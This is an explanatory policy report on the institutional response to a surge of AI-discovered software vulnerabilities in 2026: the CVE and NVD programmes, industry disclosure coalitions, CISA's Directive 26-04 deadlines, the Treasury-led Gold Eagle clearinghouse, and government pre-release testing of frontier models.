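| Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat) | Customers, through subscriptions | IBM and Red Hat, using AI models | IBM and Red Hat's engineers, using AI models |
| Athena (Chainguard) | Apparently Chainguard and its partners | Chainguard and its partners | Chainguard and its partners |
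| Open Secure AI Alliance | Apparently its member companies | It mainly builds tools for others to use | It mainly builds tools for others to use |

Akrites has the widest backing among AI developers and cloud companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the founders when the Linux Foundation (2026) announced it on 25 June. Poireault (2026) wrote that Akrites would begin accepting reports in September. The Linux Foundation reported that Alpha-Omega, also part of the foundation, gets its own money largely from technology companies, including a further $2.5 million from Amazon.

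Francis Perron (2026), who directs the response team, explained its method on the oss-security mailing list. The team will confirm each flaw, remove duplicates and normally prepare a patch before disclosure. It will also try to involve maintainers early. Jan Schaumann (2026) replied by asking whether preparing a patch before disclosure conflicts with involving maintainers early. He argued that maintainers should take part in writing every patch. In his experience, writing a patch is usually much easier than producing a clear description of the flaw and a reliable way to reproduce it.

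In tests after DARPA's competition, human reviewers rejected many AI-written repairs that had passed every automatic check, which partly supports Schaumann. A patch from outsiders can still save time for a busy volunteer, but only if checking it takes less time than writing one.

Some developers had also heard that Akrites would take over projects that fixed their software too slowly. David Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, corrected them, saying that Akrites plans to act as "maintainer of last resort" only for important software with no active maintainer. The announcement doesn't define an active maintainer. GNOME's experience suggests that the question of who counts as active will come up, because some maintainers there leave reported flaws unrepaired until the deadline.

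Lightwell is a commercial service from IBM and Red Hat, which in May announced a commitment of $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to open-source security. Techzine's *IBM and Red Hat invest $5 billion* (2026) reports that companies get the fixes through subscriptions. At the service's commercial launch, Red Hat (2026) offered repaired versions of more than 6,500 software packages.

Lightwell's most useful feature may be that it adds fixes to the old versions that companies already run. Banks often put off security updates because a new version changes other things and could break their systems. If the fix is added to the version they already use, they have less to test. Red Hat also submits the fixes to the original projects, so in time people who don't subscribe can benefit. But the tier that lets members submit flaws and receive fixes under embargo was open only to financial companies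 at launch. Hospitals and governments will have to wait for a later phase.

Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, launched Athena in June with partners including Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorganChase. According to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*, the group had by then processed more than 20,000 findings and produced 2,000 patches across 500 projects. Three weeks later Chainguard (2026) put the number of findings at more than 40,000, with 42% rated high or critical. Chainguard also calls these findings "vulnerabilities" and doesn't explain what processing them means, so it is unclear how many are confirmed flaws. The 2,000 patches are a better sign of progress, though Chainguard has not shown how many the original projects accepted.

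Athena gives security companies early information about flaws so that they can block attacks on their customers before a patch is ready. It waits until members have built a fix and these protections before passing the finding to Akrites, which then informs the maintainer. The maintainer, who knows the code best, may therefore be among the last to hear about the flaw, after many people at competing companies. If one of those people leaks it, attackers could learn of the flaw before the maintainer does.

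Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July with more than 35 founding partners, including Microsoft, IBM and Cisco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join at launch, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*. The Alliance develops open models and security tools that anyone can inspect and adapt, which could help maintainers without access to the restricted models. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says the Alliance builds on the work of Akrites. By early September, Nvidia had handed governance of the Alliance to the Linux Foundation, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026).

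Albert Veli, a participant on oss-security, worried that Akrites would duplicate an existing private list that gives makers of Linux systems early notice of fixes. Perron answered that Akrites would use such channels, not replace them. But the new efforts also overlap with one another. JPMorganChase belongs to both Akrites and Athena, and Microsoft works with Akrites, Lightwell and the Alliance. Athena sends its findings to Akrites, but Lightwell submits fixes to projects itself. In July the US government added Gold Eagle, its own clearinghouse for flaws found by AI. A maintainer could still receive reports of the same flaw from Akrites, Lightwell and a researcher who belongs to neither.

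## 2025 and 2026: CISA, NIST and the public catalogues of flaws

CVE records help people match warnings about the same flaw, and they also help companies find known flaws in their own machines. Programs called scanners do this by comparing the installed software with lists of vulnerable products. Without a record, most scanners can't detect the flaw. If the record exists but nobody has added a product list, a scanner that relies on the NVD may miss a vulnerable machine. Without a severity score, a company may not know how urgent the fix is.

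Incomplete records are common. For example, on 5 June 2026 OpenAI published CVE-2026-11326, a flaw in its Atlas browser that could expose a user's browsing history. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11326* (2026) shows that OpenAI supplied the affected versions and the remedy, but Enginsight's *CVE-2026-11326* shows no severity score and lists the flaw as awaiting analysis at NIST.

### The contract that almost ended

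On 15 April 2025, MITRE confirmed that its federal funding for running the CVE programme would lapse the next day. It had warned the programme's board in a memo earlier that week, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025) reported that Tim Peck, a researcher at the security company Securonix, feared that CVE Numbering Authorities might be unable to obtain or publish CVE numbers in a standard way.

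CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The contract was worth $57.8 million, and The Record reported that the extension would last only 11 months, until 16 March 2026.

The scare prompted several proposals to make the programme less dependent on one government. A group of board members announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit intended to take over the programme. The European Union launched its own database of flaws, and some private companies reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped. Later in 2025 CISA published two documents on its plans, in which it appeared to assert control over the programme, according to The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo as CISA, board members debate*.

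The European database gives each flaw a European number but also relies on the CVE number, and it has not become a rival to the CVE programme. An official at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, denied in August 2026 that it duplicated the American work. ENISA also now has a larger role in the CVE programme. It can appoint CNAs, and it appointed a company called VulNow on 1 July, according to a July issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. If American funding failed again, Europe would have some of the organisation it needed to continue the work, though MITRE still runs the central list.

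The programme's funding now looks safer. In January 2026 the board learned that there would be "no funding cliff in March" (CSO, 2026). CISA and MITRE had renegotiated their contract and reportedly moved the programme into a protected part of the budget. But even board members could not see all the terms, according to a summary on daily.dev (2026).

CISA remains the only sponsor. Company representatives sit on the board with officials from CISA and MITRE, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August list people from GitHub, F5 and Black Duck. The companies' representatives can influence the rules, but the contract that funds the programme is between CISA and MITRE. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads the CISA branch that coordinates the handling of flaws, said that "funding has never been an issue". Even if that is true, CISA let the contract come within hours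 of lapsing, and outsiders can't easily check whether that could happen again.

### The count passes 100,000

Both forecasts for 2026 were far too low. One came from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, and the other from Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco. The table combines figures from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) with the November count from Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026).

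| Count or forecast | CVE records |
|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48,171 |
| 2026, to mid-April | 18,247 |
| 2026, to 18 November | More than 100,000 |
| FIRST's forecast for 2026, made in February | 50,000 |
| Gamblin's forecast for 2026, reported in April | 70,135 |

The CVE programme published about 132 records a day in 2025 and 174 a day in early 2026. If the two 2026 counts are comparable, the average from mid-April to mid-November was about 375 a day. If that pace continued, the total for 2026 would be around 116,000 records.

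Some of this growth may come from minor flaws or doubtful reports. Epoch AI (2026) therefore counted only flaws rated high or critical in records from 21 well-known organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple and the Linux project. These organisations published about 1,550 such flaws in June and 2,500 in July, while the highest monthly figure before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview was about 490. Epoch AI thinks AI made flaws easier to find, but notes that more people may also have been looking. The increase is not entirely bad for defenders, because large companies usually publish a record when they have a fix ready.

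The people who process the records are struggling. GitHub, a CNA for many open-source projects, had issued more than 7,000 CVE numbers by early August, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). GitHub's Madison Ficorilli said AI-written reports had become mostly valid since the spring, but the false ones were now harder to recognise. A maintainer may find it quicker to "fix" a doubtful flaw than to prove that it doesn't exist. Katie Noble, a board member who works for Intel, did not think the CVE programme could keep up, but Cerkovnik said it would "find a way to scale".

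### NIST stops analysing every record

NIST used to try to add a severity score and a product list to every CVE record. It fell behind in early 2024 and never cleared the backlog. In 2025 its analysts completed nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year but about 6,000 fewer than the CVE programme published. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth as saying, "Our ability to keep up is just not there."

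On 15 April 2026 NIST announced that it would stop trying to analyse every flaw in the NVD. Its priorities include flaws in the KEV catalogue and flaws in software that meets a federal definition of "critical". Other flaws still appear in the NVD, but NIST labels them "lowest priority" and sets no date for analysing them. It also stopped scheduling work on its backlog of unfinished records from before 1 March. A May issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that there were about 29,000 of these, none of them in the KEV catalogue.

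NIST also stopped routinely scoring the severity of flaws that the CNA had already scored. It now reanalyses a changed record only if it knows that the change materially affects its earlier analysis. Anyone can email NIST to request an analysis, but Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) pointed out that nobody knew how quickly it would respond.

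NIST had to set priorities, and it sensibly put flaws that could cause widespread damage first. But it admits that its criteria may miss some serious flaws. A flaw in a program that only a few dozen hospitals use could be disastrous for them and still be "lowest priority", and those hospitals are unlikely to know that they should email NIST about it.

Security vendors can fill much of the gap for organisations that pay them. Tenable says NIST's decision doesn't affect its scanner, because the company writes its own checks and calculates its own scores. It also tells customers which flaws attackers are using. Tenable benefits if people think the free database is no longer enough, but it is right that scanners that depend on the NVD's product lists will now miss more flaws.

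This leaves organisations without a common reference. NIST's scores were sometimes wrong, but a bank and its software supplier could both look up the same number. Now the bank may use Tenable's score while the supplier uses its own score. The supplier may also be the CNA that scored the flaw, and it has a reason to make flaws in its products look minor. Even without such a motive, scores can differ, as CISA's and Red Hat's did for the OpenSSL flaw.

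CNAs could supply more of the missing data themselves. In May the CVE Program recognised 261 of them for doing so, about half of the 502 registered at the end of March (*CVE Announce*, 2026). In September CISA published a framework describing four dimensions of CVE data quality, according to *Change on Horizon for CVE Program* (gHale, 2026). The framework will help only if the other CNAs also find time to write better records.

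### AI companies as CNAs

At a conference on 14 April 2026, the day before NIST's announcement, Cerkovnik said that AI companies should play a larger part in the CVE programme. OpenAI was already a CNA for its own products, under a policy it published the previous November (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic became one on 28 July, for software it develops, maintains or distributes, according to Callahan (2026).

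By early August the CVE programme had given both companies permission to assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in certain other software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the rules for this six-month trial. The AI company must be able to reproduce the flaw, and a person must check it. The company must also look for duplicates, tell the maintainer before publishing and suggest a fix where it can. It may not number a flaw that matters only in an unsupported or unrealistic setup.

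The AI company also may not number a flaw in a product whose supplier is a CNA. If Claude finds another flaw in OpenSSL, for example, OpenSSL will still issue the number. If the supplier isn't a CNA, it can choose a CNA to issue the record, but the AI company may issue it if no other CNA has done so within 72 hours.

This should save time, because a developer with thousands of findings no longer has to ask another CNA to number each one. But it also creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI advertise how well their models find flaws, and a CVE record looks like outside confirmation that a finding is real. In the trial, the company that found the flaw can also decide that it deserves a record, write the description and rate the severity. The rules require a check of the severity only "where practical", and they don't require the person who confirms the flaw to be independent. This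 weakness could matter because Claude has often rated flaws as more severe than the software's maintainers have.

Ordinary software companies acting as CNAs for their own products have the opposite conflict of interest, since they may prefer not to give an embarrassing flaw a CVE number. The CVE programme has long accepted that risk because the supplier usually knows the product best. An AI company reporting a flaw in somebody else's software doesn't have that advantage.

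The 72-hour rule will probably affect volunteers most, because they are less likely to be CNAs and may not read a report within three days. The rule doesn't clearly allow the AI company to reveal an unfixed flaw after that time, since under another rule it should avoid exposing users to zero-days, and the document doesn't explain how the two fit together. The programme will review the trial when it ends, and could usefully publish the number of AI companies' records that maintainers disputed.

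### How Directive 26-04 sets deadlines

With so many new flaws, CISA wants organisations to postpone most repairs and do the urgent ones sooner. Cerkovnik said in August that security managers must be ready to convince their bosses that never patching a particular flaw "is an option". CISA had already written this approach into Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which it issued to civilian federal agencies in June, a week after an executive order called for new directives. The directive doesn't cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems.

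The directive sets each deadline from four yes-or-no questions, which CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) lists:

- Can untrusted people reach the system through a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does the exploit give the attacker total control, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for each CVE number, and each agency answers the first for its own systems. The same flaw can therefore have different deadlines on two of an agency's machines. The table rearranges the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*.

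| Flaw and system | Partial control, not automatable | Total control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed system | 14 days | 3 days and a check | 3 days | 3 days and a check |
| In KEV, internal system | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check |
| Not in KEV, exposed system | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
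| Not in KEV, internal system | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

"A check" means that the agency must also look for signs that an attacker has already broken in, because installing a patch doesn't remove an intruder. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be many months away. An agency may get a later deadline by disconnecting a system from the internet, or an earlier one if CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue.

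*Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* (Carpenter, 2026) emphasises that severity scores play no part in these deadlines. Two flaws that both scored 8.8 illustrate this. One is the OpenSSL flaw from June, and the other is CVE-2026-45659, which lets an attacker run code on servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software.

Suppose an agency has both the SharePoint and OpenSSL flaws on servers that anyone on the internet can reach. Attackers were already using the SharePoint flaw, so CISA put it in the KEV catalogue around the start of July with a three-day deadline. If it gives total control, as flaws of this kind usually do, the agency must also check for a break-in. CISA judged that the OpenSSL flaw could also give total control, but it wasn't in the catalogue and CISA didn't think attackers could automate the attack. The agency therefore has 14 days to fix it. On an internal server,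 the OpenSSL flaw could wait until the next upgrade.

The two older directives that 26-04 replaces would have treated the flaws more alike. CISA's *BOD 19-02* gave agencies 30 days to fix any flaw with a "high" score on a system exposed to the internet, so it would have covered both. Directive 22-01, the KEV rule of 2021, would also have given the agency two weeks to fix the SharePoint flaw, whether or not the server was exposed to the internet. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), that rule normally allowed two weeks for newer flaws in the catalogue and six months for those numbered before 2021. CISA could set shorter deadlines, and in May 2026 it gave agencies three days to fix a zero-day in Ivanti's software for managing phones. The new directive makes such deadlines routine and applies some of them to flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

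### Whether agencies can meet the deadlines

CISA tested the new approach on data from one large agency. Only 1% of the agency's flaws needed repair within three days, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. If other agencies have similar systems, most should save work overall. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

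Recent figures give him some support. CISA added 324 flaws to the KEV catalogue in 2026 up to 27 November, compared with 224 in the same part of 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Organisations of all kinds fully repaired only 26% of catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon figures that CISA quoted. The median full repair took 43 days. Federal agencies may do better because they have to follow CISA's orders, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the 2021 rule had no penalty for missing a deadline.

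The three days also include weekends, so an agency may have little time to test a patch released on a Friday. Sometimes there is no patch, and *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says the guidance doesn't address that case. Agencies also need good data. CISA says it answers its three questions for every CVE number, but Carpenter found that such data had not traditionally covered every flaw and that few commercial scanners could use it. NIST promised to start adding the data to the NVD on 17 June.

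Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for cloud companies to adopt matching rules. Those companies often run the same services for private customers, so private customers could get faster fixes too, although the directive doesn't cover them.

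## June to November 2026: The federal clearinghouse and CISA's reduced role

The executive order that led to Directive 26-04 gave CISA only part of the government's work on AI-enabled attacks. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CISA had led the federal response to Log4Shell, but the order put the Treasury in charge of a new national clearinghouse for software flaws.

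### What the order requires

Section 2 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also known as Executive Order 14409, sets six tasks.

| Who leads | Deadline | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | Give priority to defending the government's most sensitive systems |
| Secretary of War | 2 July | Give priority to defending the department's own systems |
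| Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July | Issue directives and guidance to protect civilian federal systems, expand AI defence services, and help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get security tools |
| Secretary of the Treasury | 2 July | Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators |
| White House budget office | 2 July | Find out whether existing grants could pay for the development of AI tools that detect flaws |
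| Office of Personnel Management | 1 August | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme |

The first two tasks require only "appropriate and expeditious action", which is so vague that it would be hard to show that anyone had failed to carry them out. CISA's task is more specific about who should benefit, and mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Few organisations of that size had access to the strongest models in June. CISA can offer a hospital help but has no power to tell it what to do. The order provides no new money, so agencies have to carry it out with whatever Congress gives them.

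The clearinghouse has the widest task. It should coordinate searches for flaws so that participants don't waste effort on the same code. It should also find and check flaws itself, decide which ones need fixing first, and help distribute the fixes. Companies take part voluntarily. The Treasury must consult the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, a White House official, but it makes the decisions. (A separate section of the order, on testing new models before their release, gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA joint responsibility.)

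The order doesn't explain why the Treasury leads. One likely reason is that the Treasury already looks after the financial sector's security, and large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, as Cybersecurity Dive pointed out in August.

Another reason for CISA's reduced role may be the president's dislike of the agency. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cites a source familiar with his thinking, who said he associates CISA with Chris Krebs, its former director, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Trump lost that election and soon dismissed Krebs. This explanation rests on one anonymous source, but the Treasury's role was not a last-minute change, since a draft that Axios described in May already had CISA helping the Treasury set up the clearinghouse.

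### How Gold Eagle handles a report

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July. This was 12 days after the deadline for forming it, but the White House said the clearinghouse was already receiving and ranking reports.

If a power company runs an AI model over its software and finds a flaw in an open-source component, it can report the flaw through VINCE. CERT/CC already used this platform to coordinate difficult disclosures, though White House officials called it new, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Automated tools then look for earlier reports of the same flaw, help check whether the new one is real, and rank it. Paul Ruggiero of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, told Cybersecurity Dive that the ranked reports go to CERT/CC "for potential coordinated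 vulnerability disclosure", so CERT/CC may decide not to take up the company's report.

If CERT/CC takes it up, the maintainer still has to produce a fix, perhaps with help from experts in the clearinghouse. Gold Eagle should then tell agencies and companies which fixes to install first. Officials have described this step in the least detail, although it could be the most useful for a small hospital or water company.

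Gold Eagle also looks for flaws itself. A senior White House official told reporters that it would use Mythos and other closed models.

The table compares what officials have said about the clearinghouse with what they have not disclosed.

| | Official statements | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Management | The Treasury manages it, and CISA helps to run it | Who makes the daily decisions, and how many people work on it |
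| Money | It uses the government's existing resources | Its budget |
| Participants | Open-source groups and infrastructure companies | Their names |
| Searches | It uses Mythos and other closed models | Which other models it uses, and whose software it searches |
| Ranking | Automated tools and AI help to rank reports | The criteria |
| Results | It was receiving reports by 14 July | The number of reports, duplicates and fixes |

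A month after the launch, CISA issued a fact sheet that described Gold Eagle more modestly than the White House had. The White House had announced a system that could receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". CISA called it "a software capability" for receiving, checking and merging reports. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) also describes a tool that finds duplicate reports and helps check them. Neither description mentions writing fixes, the step where open-source projects have fallen furthest behind.

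The government appears to have published no figures on Gold Eagle's work by early December. It could publish the number of reports and fixes without exposing anyone, as Anthropic does.

### Would it help maintainers?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the consulting firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing and handling flaws, supports the idea if the government carries it out well. She told Cybersecurity Dive that checking reports before they reach maintainers, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would be of "real value".

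Four people reported the same OpenSSL flaw between March and May. If they had all reported it to the clearinghouse, OpenSSL would have had to read only one report. But they went to OpenSSL, and most people who find a flaw will probably keep going to the maintainer first. Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, expects people to use the clearinghouse mainly for flaws that need national coordination. Moussouris points out that it can't coordinate searches by researchers who don't take part. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she suggests a smaller, more realistic benefit, which is that participants may spend less computing power searching the same code.

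The benefit could still be large if the AI developers send their findings to Gold Eagle, because a few companies now produce thousands of reports. It is not known whether they do, and several already support Akrites, which also removes duplicates.

Lorenc thinks the concern about false reports is "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become better at sorting real flaws from false ones. Anthropic's figures partly support him, since outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed. But a real flaw may be a duplicate or much less serious than Claude rates it. Checking severity could save maintainers more time than checking whether the flaw exists, especially since they have often disagreed with Claude's ratings. Lorenc has an interest in the question, because Chainguard runs Athena, which does some of the same work.

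Moussouris doubts that a central body can rank repairs correctly for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency at once. She argues that the answers to two or three of the four questions in Directive 26-04 depend on the organisation. That count seems too high, since CISA itself answers all but one of them, though her point does apply to internet exposure. Gold Eagle can tell a hospital that a flaw is dangerous, but the hospital still has to work out which of its machines are exposed.

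The experts were most positive about the clearinghouse's potential to spread warnings and advice. The government may know which industries foreign spies or criminal gangs are targeting, and could use this to help maintainers decide what to fix first. It could also tell factory operators who can't install a fix how to reduce the danger in other ways. When users write their own fixes for software its maintainer no longer supports, the clearinghouse could tell other users about them.

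Advice that defenders can follow without a patch may be especially important. In March the security company Mandiant found that patches came an average of seven days after exploits, so warnings issued only after a patch would often come too late.

### Who should run it

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, which secures AI-written code, sees no need for the clearinghouse. He told Cybersecurity Dive that private companies were already doing a great job and that Congress had assigned CISA to warn people about flaws. He wants to restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with companies. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, also found it unclear why the government had not given existing organisations more resources.

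Stamos is probably right that the government doesn't need to repeat work that Akrites or Athena can do. But those groups mainly help maintainers and their own members, and a small utility may have no connection to either group. Someone still has to warn such utilities, and CISA had more experience doing so than the Treasury. Rebuilding CISA would take time, though, and maintainers already had thousands of unfixed flaws when the clearinghouse opened.

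Moussouris's objection to the Treasury is about trust. Researchers and maintainers have worked with CERT/CC for decades and also have relationships with CISA. She says the Treasury has neither those relationships nor the job of coordinating disclosure. Reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary, so researchers who don't trust it can report elsewhere.

The government has partly addressed concerns about the Treasury's role. Outside researchers submit reports through CERT/CC's platform, so they don't have to deal with Treasury officials, and CISA says it is helping to run the clearinghouse. But the Treasury still manages it, and a department responsible for finance may understand the risks to a bank better than those to a water company. Publishing the criteria for ranking flaws would help outsiders judge whether this is a problem.

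CERT/CC may also have too few analysts. Moussouris says it can't afford enough of them, and Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait for weeks or months. Between May and November, Anthropic alone reported about 21 flaws a day to maintainers. If CERT/CC received only those reports and an analyst spent half a day on each, it would need about 15 full-time analysts.

Ruggiero says that VINCE will use automation and AI to analyse the reports, which should reduce the time each one takes. CERT/CC is unlikely to stop needing analysts soon, since even Anthropic relies on people to check its models' findings. The White House promised to use existing resources, so CERT/CC probably did not receive enough money to hire many more people.

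### A store of unrepaired flaws

Gold Eagle may collect details of serious flaws in many companies' products before anyone has fixed them. Moussouris warns that one break-in there could reveal them all, so an attacker would no longer need to break into more than a thousand separate organisations.

CERT/CC, Anthropic and the industry groups already hold reports of unrepaired flaws that could leak. A national clearinghouse could add to the danger by bringing together findings that are now held separately, including flaws in software that runs power stations and banks. Government agencies also make mistakes with secrets. According to Luta Security, keys to CISA's accounts on Amazon's cloud were in a public code repository for six months.

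Moussouris recommends strict limits on who can see the reports, and a plan for responding if attackers get in. The White House's announcement doesn't describe any such protections. Neither the announcement nor the order addresses whether the NSA, which the Treasury has to consult, may use the reports to spy on foreign targets. That uncertainty might make a company hesitate to report a flaw.

Even a secure and well-staffed clearinghouse would need a way to measure its effect. Moussouris wants the government to record how many flaws people fix, how long the fixes take and how often the same mistakes recur, starting before the clearinghouse has much effect. Otherwise nobody will know whether later improvements came from Gold Eagle, the industry groups or better AI models. She also supports going beyond a voluntary clearinghouse by paying open-source maintainers and considering laws that make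 commercial software companies liable for flaws.

### CISA's cuts and lost partnerships

CISA lost about a third of its staff between the start of 2025 and May 2026 through buyouts and budget cuts, Axios reported. More than a thousand people left, including experts in AI security. The agency's chief AI officer left in 2025, and nobody had replaced her by May 2026. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says the administration forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials. The agency also had no Senate-confirmed director, and Sean Plankey, the president's nominee, withdrew in 2026.

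In his next budget, the president proposed cutting up to $707 million more and as many as 766 jobs, another quarter of CISA's staff. Meanwhile, acting director Nick Andersen told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for its most important work. That would replace fewer than a third of those who had left, and the new employees would at first lack their predecessors' experience and contacts.

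The agency also lost several of the groups through which it had worked with people outside the federal government:

- In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated Log4Shell. They were then studying Chinese break-ins at American phone companies.
- In March 2025 the department ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had let infrastructure companies and officials discuss threats without holding public meetings.
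- In September 2025 CISA stopped funding the Multi-State ISAC, through which state and local governments warn each other about attacks.

These losses directly affect the defense against AI-enabled attacks. If a hospital discovers a new attack method, CISA needs someone who can understand it and knows which other hospitals and companies to call. An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom at CISA to tell about a threat, and that the remaining staff seemed less free to work with industry than before.

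CISA did not receive early access to Mythos, although other agencies did. Andersen joined the White House's first calls with technology companies about the new models, but one source said he had little influence. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, said that CISA would normally tell policymakers how threats were changing and how companies were responding, but that it no longer had enough experienced people to do so.

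Andersen disagreed that the White House had pushed CISA aside. At a conference in June, he said that anyone who searched the order for the agency's name would "see us all over" it, Cybersecurity Dive reported. CISA would help secure AI models, use AI to defend networks, advise companies and state governments, and help the Treasury set up the clearinghouse.

CISA appears in three of Section 2's six tasks but leads only one. It began that task by issuing Directive 26-04 eight days after Trump signed the order. This speed suggests that CISA could still do work that relied on its own staff and its power over federal agencies. Helping private companies is harder with fewer staff because CISA usually has to persuade the companies to cooperate.

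Even before the cuts, some experts had questioned how well CISA protected infrastructure, so restoring its old budget might not be enough. But others still see it as the natural agency to lead. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that recommended giving CISA the lead in protecting AI models and data centres.

### The White House task force

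On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He had just ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). The other leaders are:

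- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law;
- Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Department of War;
- Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management.

The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its job is to coordinate how the government deals with AI companies, infrastructure operators, and consumer, religious and public-interest groups. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the group would have.

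At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's council of science and technology advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three subjects for the report: cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, biological and other technologies that people could use for harm, and how to control AI models and assign accountability for them.

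Geller reported that CISA still had no visible role in the task force by early November. Its staff may be advising the group in private, and Clayton's position gives the group access to intelligence about foreign attackers. But none of the four leaders runs an agency whose main job is to help infrastructure companies defend themselves. A power company that wants to describe a weakness in its equipment may prefer to speak to engineers who know the industry.

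On 12 November the task force discussed how to get infrastructure companies to report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Michael also described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Ferguson helps lead the task force, and his agency, the Federal Trade Commission, takes companies to court for failing to protect customers' data. Companies may therefore be reluctant to tell the task force about a break-in unless they know the agency can't use the information against them.

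## June to October 2026: Government testing of new models, and NIST's standards

The June executive order also covers unreleased AI models. In April, Anthropic had decided on its own which companies would get Mythos Preview first. Under Section 3 of the order, developers can instead have the government examine a powerful model before the first companies receive it and help choose those companies.

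### How Section 3 works

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with four steps, which the White House text describes:

1. The agencies develop a classified *benchmark*, a set of tests that measures a model's hacking abilities, and choose a threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides whether a model reaches the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". The director must first consult CISA and White House officials.
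3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The terms have to protect the developer's secrets and limit how officials use the model.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, partly to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the public may not be able to use the model until long after that. If the process had existed in April, the NSA could have tested Mythos Preview for up to a month before Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the others received it. Officials could have asked Anthropic to include power and water companies, which it did not set out to reach until June. But the partners might have started their repairs a month later, while other developers kept working on their own models.

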